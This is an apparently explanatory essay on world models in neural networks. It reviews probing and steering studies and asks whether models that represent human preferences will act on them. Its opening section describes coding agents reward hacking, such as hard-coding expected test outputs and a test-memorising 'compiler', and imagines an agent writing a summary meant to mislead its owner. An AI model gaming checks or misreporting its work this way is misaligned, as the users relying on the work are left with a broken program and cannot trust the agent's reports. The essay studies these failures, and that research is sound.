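# What evidence of world models in AI implies about whether AI will understand, and care about, human preferences

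## The inference and the four questions it depends on

In AI research, a world model is an internal representation whose parts and changes correspond to those of the thing that produced the data. A taxi driver's mental map of a city is a familiar example. Since the early 2020s, researchers have found such representations in neural networks that were given only lists of moves or ordinary text, never a board or a map. Some people reason that if a network can recover the state of a game from a list of moves, a more capable one should recover what people want from what they write, and will then act on it. Much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that pursue something other than what people want, so it matters whether this reasoning holds.

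These networks are sequence models. Engineers train them to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a game move or a word. The network guesses, and the training procedure compares the guess with the item that came next, then slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to make the right answer more likely next time. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023), Kenneth Li, who led the best-known of these experiments, compares the process to a guessing game that the network plays with itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main example of sequence models. Most of their training consists of predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train them further, on human ratings or on tasks that a program can check.

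As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information these hold, a researcher picks a quantity, such as whether a certain square on a board is empty, and trains a probe to predict it. The probe is a small classifier or regression that is given only the activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the quantity is decodable. In steering, the researcher changes the activations along a chosen direction while the network is running and checks whether its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic, where researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They set the activation along that direction to ten times its normal maximum. When a user then asked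 the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

### A coding agent and its user

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to make three failing tests pass. Each test feeds an order to the shop's shipping calculator and compares the result with an expected price. The owner wants a calculator that works for every order. The grader, meaning the person or automated process that scores the model's output, checks only whether the three tests pass. The agent can fix the calculator, or it can write code that recognises the three test orders and returns the expected prices. The grader will give both programs the same score.

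Real agents do take such shortcuts. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) defines as passing evaluation checks without completing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists examples, including altering the tests or their expected outputs and writing code that fits only the sample inputs the agent can see. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that check the same features in combination, and measured the difference in pass rates. Every leading agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that worked by memorising the test inputs.

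Zhao and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole gap to reward hacking. Weaker models showed larger gaps, and a weak model may fail the combined tests because it could not build a coherent program. Such a result doesn't show whether the agent lacked the skill, lacked a correct idea of what the user wanted, or had both and did something else.

"What the user wants" also covers several things. An intention is what a person is trying to bring about with a request or action. The shop owner, for example, intends to get a calculator that charges the right price. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y", and distinguishes them from matters of fact. The owner might rather have an honest report that one test still fails than three passes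 obtained by a trick. The preferences people state can differ from the ones they show in their choices, and both can differ from the ones they hold on reflection. An owner who says that quality comes first may still accept, late at night, any change that makes the tests pass.

A value is a general and lasting standard by which a person ranks outcomes, such as honesty or security. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), adapting the philosopher Charles Taylor, defines a value as a criterion used in choice that is not merely instrumental. People construct their preferences partly out of their values, so *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence about values and rejects them as the target of alignment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that a person's intentions can be misinformed or harmful,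 and that the preferences people reveal in behaviour may reflect addiction, or low expectations after a life of misfortune. An AI system could model a person's values, intentions or preferences accurately and model the other two badly.

Finally, "caring" has a purely functional meaning here. A system cares about an outcome if that outcome governs its choices across situations, whether or not it has feelings. An agent that cared about the shop's calculator would repair it even if nobody was going to look at the code.

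### The argument and its critics

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, took an early step of the inference in a letter to his newsletter's readers in August 2023, *Does AI Understand the World?* Ng had until then avoided saying that an AI system "understands" anything, because no agreed scientific test separates understanding from the appearance of it. What persuaded him was Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and whose activations appeared to capture the current position. Ng had "little doubt" that language models trained on human text build world models too, and concluded that "to some extent, they do understand the world". He stopped there. His letter contains nothing about human wants, still less about acting on them. To get that far a person needs further premises:

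1. Networks trained only on prediction have formed accurate internal models of boards and maps.
2. What people want shapes the text they write, much as the state of a board shapes the moves that players make.
3. So capable language models will form accurate internal models of what people want.
4. So those language models will act to bring it about.

The analogy between board states and human preferences is weaker than it looks in the list. Li's article in The Gradient compares the network to a crow at a window that listens to two friends calling out their Othello moves. The crow learns to call out legal moves itself and keeps track of the board with birdseed. Li then lists what the crow may be missing, including that winning makes a player happy and that one friend once played badly on purpose to cheer up the other. These facts concern what people want, and the crow doesn't need them to name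 a legal move. Information about what people want is useful to a network trained on prediction only where it helps predict what comes next. In ordinary writing it often does, which makes the second premise plausible.

Other people reject the argument much earlier. They think a language model holds only surface statistics, a vast record of which words tend to occur together, and represents nothing behind the words. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is the most careful defence of this view. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use their words to do, and argue that a system trained on the words alone cannot learn it. In their example, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person begs for help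 in building a weapon against a bear, it has no idea what the message is about. Bender and Koller accept that people's intentions shape what they write, but deny that a learner could recover the intentions from the writing.

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) said more bluntly that a language model's text does not rest on "any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind". Bender (2026) repeated in a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form.

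The usual reply is that a training task reveals little about how a network comes to perform it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likens the step from "trained on strings" to "can only represent strings" to concluding that people, who learn language from sound, can represent only sound. The board experiments are direct evidence against the claim that learning to predict a sequence cannot produce a model of anything behind it. The octopus argument has also proved a poor forecast. When Bender and Koller sent the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it returned "You're not going to get away with this!"; the models of 2026 handle such requests without difficulty. A defender can answer that current models also learn from human ratings and from running code, and so no longer count as systems trained on form alone. That answer preserves the theoretical claim, but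 the claim then loses its relevance to the systems people now use.

Part of the sceptical case still holds. Beckmann and Queloz argue against it but grant that memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb operate alongside more structured representations in the same models, and they recommend asking which mechanism performs a given task. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, object to Ng's conclusion on different grounds. They accept that networks may have world models but doubt that this amounts to understanding. They borrow a thought experiment about a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. An observer could track every domino while the machine tests 641 and still miss the reason one particular domino never falls, which is that 641 is prime. Similarly, a model might track every file in the shop owner's project without representing what the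 project is for. One could add such facts to the world model, but Gupta and Pruthi note that this makes the theory harder to test.

### Four questions for any system

Arguments about "understanding" are therefore a poor guide to a particular system. The premises yield narrower questions, which experiments can address:

1. Is information about what people want decodable from the system's activations?
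2. Does the system use that information?
3. Is the information accurate in new cases?
4. Does it govern the system's choices in people's favour?

To test decodability in the coding agent, a researcher could collect sessions in which half the users want a working calculator and the other half want only passing tests, perhaps to demonstrate the testing software. The researcher would then train a probe to distinguish the two kinds of session using the agent's activations. A high score can mislead, because the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the user's intention, such as the word "demo" in the request. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in language research, where a probe for grammatical category may actually be detecting which word is present. A low score is also inconclusive, because a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent,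 as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out.

Activations can also contain information that has no effect on what a network does. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, and in the weakest sense of representation that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, this makes it a representation of excitement, whether or not it influences anything the person does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. To test whether the coding agent uses the information, a researcher would use steering, shifting the activations from "this user wants a working program" towards "this user wants passing tests" and checking whether the agent starts to write lookup tables. If the code stays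 the same, the probe may have found information that the agent doesn't use.

A representation that drives behaviour can still be wrong. Suppose one of the three tests mistakenly checks for a price that contradicts the shop's published rates. An internal estimate that amounts to "users want their tests to pass" would be wrong here, although it would have been right in nearly every project the agent met in training. Only cases like this can show whether the agent has a model of the user or a rule that usually gives the same answer. *From Word to World* (2025) found something similar with language models trained to predict how text-based environments change. The models could track a situation over long stretches, but their robustness depended heavily on how much of the relevant behaviour the training had covered.

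Suppose the agent passes all of these tests. Its activations encode the owner's intention, its behaviour depends on that information, and the information is correct even about the faulty test. The agent may still hard-code the three prices and use its accurate picture of the owner to write a summary that the owner will believe. Knowing what people want does not supply a motive to satisfy them; swindlers need that knowledge too. Probes help less here because, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, the method suits belief-like states and has no obvious extension to goals. If the tests cover everything the owner wants, an agent that serves the owner and one that serves the grader may write exactly the same code. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from what the agent does in more than one case where the owner's interests and the grader's score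 conflict.

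## Measuring what a model represents about a board, a map or a date

The clearest evidence that a network can recover the hidden state behind a sequence comes from board games, because a researcher can work out the true state of the board at every move and compare it with a probe's output. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board. A list of moves therefore shows where each disc was placed, but you have to replay the game to find out what colour it is now.

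### The Othello-GPT experiment

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It has 25.3 million parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies next to B4, that discs have colours or that there is a board. The model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second copy was trained on about 140,000 championship games.

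Before training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 93.29% of the time. This fell to 0.01% after training on the random games and 5.17% after training on the championship games. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C4, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so memorising whole games can't explain the result.

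They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%. Nonlinear probes, which are tiny neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%.

A powerful enough nonlinear probe might reconstruct the board from a record of the moves, and its success would then reveal nothing about the network. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. The error rate stayed above 25%, so the probe evidently needed something that training had added.

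Finally, the researchers edited the activations while the network was running. For each of 1,000 positions, they picked one square to change and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information and would partly undo it. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.23 to 0.22.

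Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce. Othello-GPT still mostly predicted the right moves after these edits, and errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. This is evidence against the idea that the network stores only a summary of the move sequence, which the probe translates into a board. If it did, no summary would correspond to an impossible board, and the network would have no basis for its predictions.

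### Mine and theirs

The network seemed to store the board in a form that a weighted sum could not read, which was puzzling because neural networks mostly compute weighted sums. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels, which marked discs as black or white. Othello-GPT instead tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

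Algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let *c* be the colour of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white. Let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let *m* be +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then *c* = *m* × *t*. If the network stores *m*, a probe that reads *m* = +1 as black will be right on black's turns and wrong on white's. Adding *t* doesn't help, because no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is presumably how the original probes succeeded.

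The accuracy of the linear probes fits this explanation. At an average point in a game, a little under half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 73% of the time. The linear probes for black and white that Nanda and colleagues tested were right 75% of the time.

With the squares relabelled as mine, yours or empty, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly better than the best nonlinear probe for black and white. The new labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once it is clear whose turn it is. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes this as viewing the board from an egocentric perspective.

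Nanda and colleagues also simplified steering. Instead of making many small adjustments guided by a nonlinear probe, they added a single vector at each layer, pointing in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for the chosen square. Errors per position fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc this way, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

They took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white seem the obvious categories to a person looking at an Othello board, but a researcher who used only linear probes with those labels would have reported that the network had no good model of the board. Nobody can write down the true labels for what people want nearly as confidently, so a failed probe for an intention or a value is even harder to interpret.

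Othello-GPT was one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models slightly worse at the game.

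Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes, so they searched for a linear mapping between different models' activations and found similarities of roughly 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes, but it is weaker in one respect, because two networks can resemble each other without either representing a board. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 random games and still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so a shared and accurate model of the board cannot fully explain the similarity. The study's separate finding of near-perfect legal play across seven architectures does extend the original result.

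### Chess players, places and dates

Random games contain no strategy, and the techniques had worked poorly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this version had been trained on too few games, and so trained networks on 16 million chess games from the public site Lichess. The input was each game as a string of characters in standard notation, and the networks learned to predict the next character. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

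Linear probes identified which of 13 possible contents a square had with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's internal board by subtracting the matching direction from the activations. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. Without the edit, the network usually tried to move the missing piece. The edit also blurred the internal positions of neighbouring pawns.

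The chess network also represented the players' skill, which is not on the board. Estimating skill helps predict the next move because strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen trained a probe to separate players rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

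To raise this estimate, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. From the normal starting position this barely helped, raising the win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%. From positions that began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The network probably continues these games as weak players would, because random openings resemble weak play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network could therefore play better chess than it did, and its estimate of the players' skill affected how well it played.

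In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied ordinary language models rather than game-playing ones. They fed place names to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last piece of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those activations. One set had 39,585 names from around the world, such as "Caspian Sea", and two others covered the United States and New York City. For dates, they used the names of historical figures, the titles of songs, films and books, and New York Times headlines.

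The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The largest model reached 0.91 for world places, 0.84 for historical figures and only 0.36 for New York City. Larger models scored higher on every set, and nonlinear probes did little or no better than linear ones.

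Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that responded to place or time. They set one of these neurons to different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work was written, and the predicted decade changed. They claimed only that the models have the ingredients of a world model, because a map of fixed positions does not describe how anything changes.

### How high is a high score?

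A score of 0.91 sounds impressive, but part of it may come from the names themselves. The place names in this experiment included "Iowa's Dallas County", and anyone who reads "Iowa" can estimate the latitude without a map in their head. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a simple description of the input. The ceiling is the best score available from the whole input. The headroom is the difference between them, and a probe earns credit for the share of the headroom it recovers:

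share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe in the shop owner's coding agent identifies with 92% accuracy whether a user wants a working program or only passing tests, and that perfect accuracy is possible. If a simple word counter gets 90% by looking for "demo", the probe achieves (92 − 90) / (100 − 90), or 20%, of the possible improvement over the word counter. If the word counter gets 50%, the same probe achieves 84% of the possible improvement.

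For a numerical quantity *T* and a simple description *O*, the floor is 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*), where the fraction is the share of the variation in *T* that remains once *O* is known. Replacing *O* with the full input gives the ceiling. Nobody can calculate these values exactly outside artificial tasks, so Garg estimates the floor by training several standard predictors on *O* and keeping the best.

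We can learn almost nothing about the network from a probe's score when there is no headroom between the floor and the ceiling. This happens when every user who wants a demonstration says so, which raises the floor to the ceiling, or when users give no hint of what they want, which lowers the ceiling to the floor.

The ceiling matters most when conditions change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and probed them for a quantity that indicates how precise the studies are as a group. On noisier studies, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the data were also less informative, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The networks extracted about as much from the data as before, with the share of the headroom recovered going from 78% to 82%. Without the ceiling, the lower score could be mistaken for a representation breaking down.

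Garg then applied the method to the founding experiments. The table below shows most of the results. Where a cell gives two figures, they are for a smaller and a larger version of Llama-2.

| Quantity and probe | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello, black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
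| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79, 0.89 | 75%, 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.75 | 21%, 54% |
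| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97, 0.97 | 94%, 94% |

### Boards against the floor

For Othello, the simple description records whether anyone has played on a square, who did so and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. A predictor given only this information is right 80% of the time. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe for black and white scores 0.74, so its share of the headroom is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.30. The share is negative because the probe does worse than the simple description, so its score is no evidence that the network computes the flips.

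This calculation slightly disadvantages the probe because the floor comes from a more flexible kind of predictor. When Garg used linear predictors for both, the floor dropped to 0.76 and the share rose to −7%, but the conclusion did not change. Adding the network's activations to the simple description did not improve the predictions of black and white.

With the squares relabelled as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom. This score and the −30% come from the same network playing the same kind of game, so a normalised score measures only how well one way of reading a network works.

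The 45% for the nonlinear probe probably understates the original finding. Garg used only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than the original experiment, and describes the resulting scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues reported a 1.7% error rate, or an accuracy of 0.983, which would be about nine-tenths of the way from the same floor to perfect accuracy.

So the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board still holds, and it doesn't depend on probe scores alone. Editing the activations changed which moves the network predicted, and no baseline computed from the move list can account for that. It is less clear that the network relies on this representation throughout a game, because Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half it often settles on the legal moves before the full board is readable from its activations.

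A floor also depends on what its designer counts as simple. In Othello, a floor based only on the square and the move number is 0.62, and adding the last four moves raises it to 0.66. A description that approximated the flips with a rule of thumb would score above 0.80, which would leave a smaller gap between the floor and the probes' scores.

This bears on the chess results, which Garg did not re-examine. On a scale from the accuracy of probes on Karvonen's untrained networks to perfect accuracy, the board probe covers about 98% of the distance and the skill probe about 69%. But an untrained network is a weak baseline. In Othello, nonlinear probes on an untrained network reached about 75%, five points below the simple description. A tally of blunders and opening choices might well predict a chess player's strength better than an untrained network does. The steering experiment is therefore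 better evidence than the skill probe's 90.5% accuracy that the model estimates skill internally.

### Maps and dates against the floor

For places, the simple description is the spelling of the name, broken into runs of two to four characters. Spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61 for the world, about two-thirds of the published score. The probes still recover 63% to 77% of the headroom for the world and the United States. The true shares may be higher, because Garg could not estimate the ceiling for place names and set it to 1, the highest possible value. But a better way of predicting location from spelling would raise the floor and lower the shares.

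Another kind of floor comes from how words occur together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Without a language model, these vectors predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the same collection with an R² between 0.48 and 0.66. Some of the signal came from odd associations. The vectors for eastern places were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western places were closer to those for the names of American universities. But within a single country, the predictions had almost no relation to the true positions. A predictor that combined spelling with word vectors would probably set a higher floor than either does alone.

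*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why the maps appear. Words for nearby places occur together more often than words for distant ones, and the same holds for dates. The paper proves that this pattern is enough to produce a map-like arrangement in simple word-vector models, and it finds similar arrangements in large language models. A map that a network builds from statistics is still a map if its parts correspond to the world. But if counts of which words occur together are enough to produce a map, then finding one is weak evidence that a network can infer something those counts don't reveal.

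Gurnee and Tegmark had raised a different doubt about their own result. A model might store only which country each place belongs to, and the probe could then learn each country's coordinates and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. They measured error as the share of other places that lie closer to the true location than the prediction does, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from its neighbours but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents position itself, which seems fair. The probes for dates generalised better, with the error for historical figures rising only from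 0.115 to 0.119 when a whole century was left out.

The scores don't support the claim about New York City. Spelling alone gives 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model's score of 0.36 is within that range, and the smallest model's 0.22 is below it. Names in the city often contain a borough or a number, which is enough to locate them roughly. With a whole borough left out, the largest model's error was 0.43, not far from random guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on New York and suggested that still larger ones might form detailed maps of individual cities. Current models are far more capable than Llama-2 and may have such maps, but these scores can't show it, since a larger model may just make better use of the same clues in the names.

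### Truth across datasets

Text shows less directly whether a statement is true than where a place is on a map. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that true and false statements separate along a direction in a language model's activations. It tested whether a probe trained on one set of statements would work on another set with a different topic and structure.

Garg's floors, the scores of a predictor that sees only the wording, show why that kind of test is necessary. On statements that compare two numbers, the floor is 97% to 99%, so a truth probe trained and tested on them proves little. But wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help to judge whether a Spanish word has been translated correctly into English, and there the floor is 49%, which is chance. Truth probes trained on the same number comparisons reach 97% on the translations. Probes trained on statements about cities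 and their negations score 96% and 99% on negated translations, against a floor of 50%. The claim is better supported in these cases than any claim about maps.

The successful probes were all trained on statements in opposite forms, such as "larger than" together with "smaller than". Probes trained on only one form did poorly. A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 55% in the 70-billion one. A score of 7% is much worse than guessing and suggests that the probe had learned to detect whether the first number was bigger, which coincides with truth in the training statements and with falsehood in the test statements. Probes trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations were right 75% of the time in the smaller model and 37% in the larger.

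A probe for what users want can go wrong in the same way if all its training examples express those wants in one form. Published probes for users' age and education predict these traits from the model's activations only slightly better than the wording of the conversations does.

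## Checking that a representation is used and holds up in new cases

A probe can mislead even when it outperforms a well-chosen baseline. The network may not use the information the probe finds, or its representation may be accurate in familiar situations and wrong elsewhere.

### Does the network use what a probe can read?

Steering is one way to test whether a network uses a representation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes another, the removal test. The researcher finds the direction that a probe reads, deletes it from the activations and measures how much the network's performance changes. In a patching test, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activations from the first run into the second. If the copied part carries the quantity in question, the second run's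 output should move towards the first's. Steering needs no second input, but it can push activations to values that never occur naturally, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used patching to test whether the probe that reads a quantity best also finds the direction that the network uses. They ran Llama-2-7B on 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and probed the activations for the birth year. They then replaced the component along the probe's direction in one person's activations with the same component from another person's. If the network uses that direction, replacing the component for someone born in the 1920s with the one for someone born in the 1980s should move the predicted decade towards the 1980s.

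An ordinary linear probe, which only minimises prediction error, read the birth year most accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.07 on a scale where guessing the average scores 1. But swapping along its direction left the mean squared error between the model's predicted decade and the target at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A ridge probe, which also penalises large weights, read the year less accurately, with an error of 0.25, but swapping along its direction reduced the decade error to 7.1. This is close to the 6.4 that Emneby and colleagues got by searching directly for a direction that makes swaps work.

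The reason lies in how a probe sets its weights. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. For each of these directions,

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose the network uses a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance with birth year of 0.5, and ignores another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0001, about what chance would produce with 8,000 prompts. The ordinary probe gives the useful direction a weight of 0.125 and the useless one a weight of 1. With the penalty that worked best on Llama, λ/*n* is 1.25, and the weights become about 0.095 and 0.00008.

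Testing a probe on new examples sometimes exposes the problem. The ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people outside its training data, while the ridge probe's barely changed. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small network trained on sequences from a simple random process. There, the ordinary probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on new sequences, but it still had almost no effect on the output.

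These results cover one language model, and even the best direction removed only about half of the error. They also make a failed intervention harder to interpret, because the network may not use the information, or the probe may have found a direction that is useless for intervening.

### Readable early, causal later or never

That ambiguity affects *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a study of when representations start to matter. Xun tested six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Xun tested each model at eight points in training, on four kinds of narrow task with a fixed set of answers. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly in every model, but the models' own answers lagged far behind. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the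 largest model's answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over the course of training.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. It helped in only one, and that effect was gone by the next measurement.

Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal, and that larger models don't close the gap. The gap is well documented, but "before" overstates the result, since in most of these models the direction never became causal. Xun tried only one simple kind of edit, at one place in the network, and the direction that reads best may not be the right one to edit. For the two largest models, measurement noise was greater than the largest effect found in any model. A repeat on two models from another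 family, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern more weakly. The study is a good reason not to assume that a direction found by a probe can be used to change a model's behavior, but it is weak evidence that the models ignored the information.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the opposite order. For 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech, they measured how sensitive a model's prediction error was to tiny changes along the directions that a probe reads. Sensitivity first peaked before the probe's score rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller of two Pythia models, and for 9 in the larger. Training was therefore already acting on these directions while the probes still read them poorly. Many of the peaks came between training steps 64 and 1,000. Xun's first measurement was at step 1,000, so that study could have missed an early period of influence. The two studies also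 measured different things, and the usual order is still unsettled.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

A network can also rely on an internal picture that is wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The real street grid had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data did not include a map.

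The usual check is whether the network's next move is legal, but this can be a weak test. In one simple game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its next move is legal more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked beyond the next step. A network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. If the routes lead to different places, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. The researchers scored both abilities from 0 to 1.

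They also introduced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, with a fixed probability at each step, and checked whether the network still reached the destination by a valid route. The table compares three sets of training routes. The "varied" shortest routes come from randomly altering the street lengths, much as traffic would.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Same-place score | Different-place score | Valid routes with 10% detours |
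|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, varied | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the first found the shortest route in 97% of cases. When detours were added at 1% of turns, the first network's rate of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

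The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes that the random-route network produced. The map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the strange map.

Yet this network also coped best with detours, which shows that a network can fail a strict test of coherence and still be robust in practice. It produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, and 74% when three-quarters were. MIT's news article about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, overstates the problem when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

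### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. But Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, from the fact that planets move in ellipses, without knowing why they do. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation supplies the reason. The force between a planet and its sun is

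*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.
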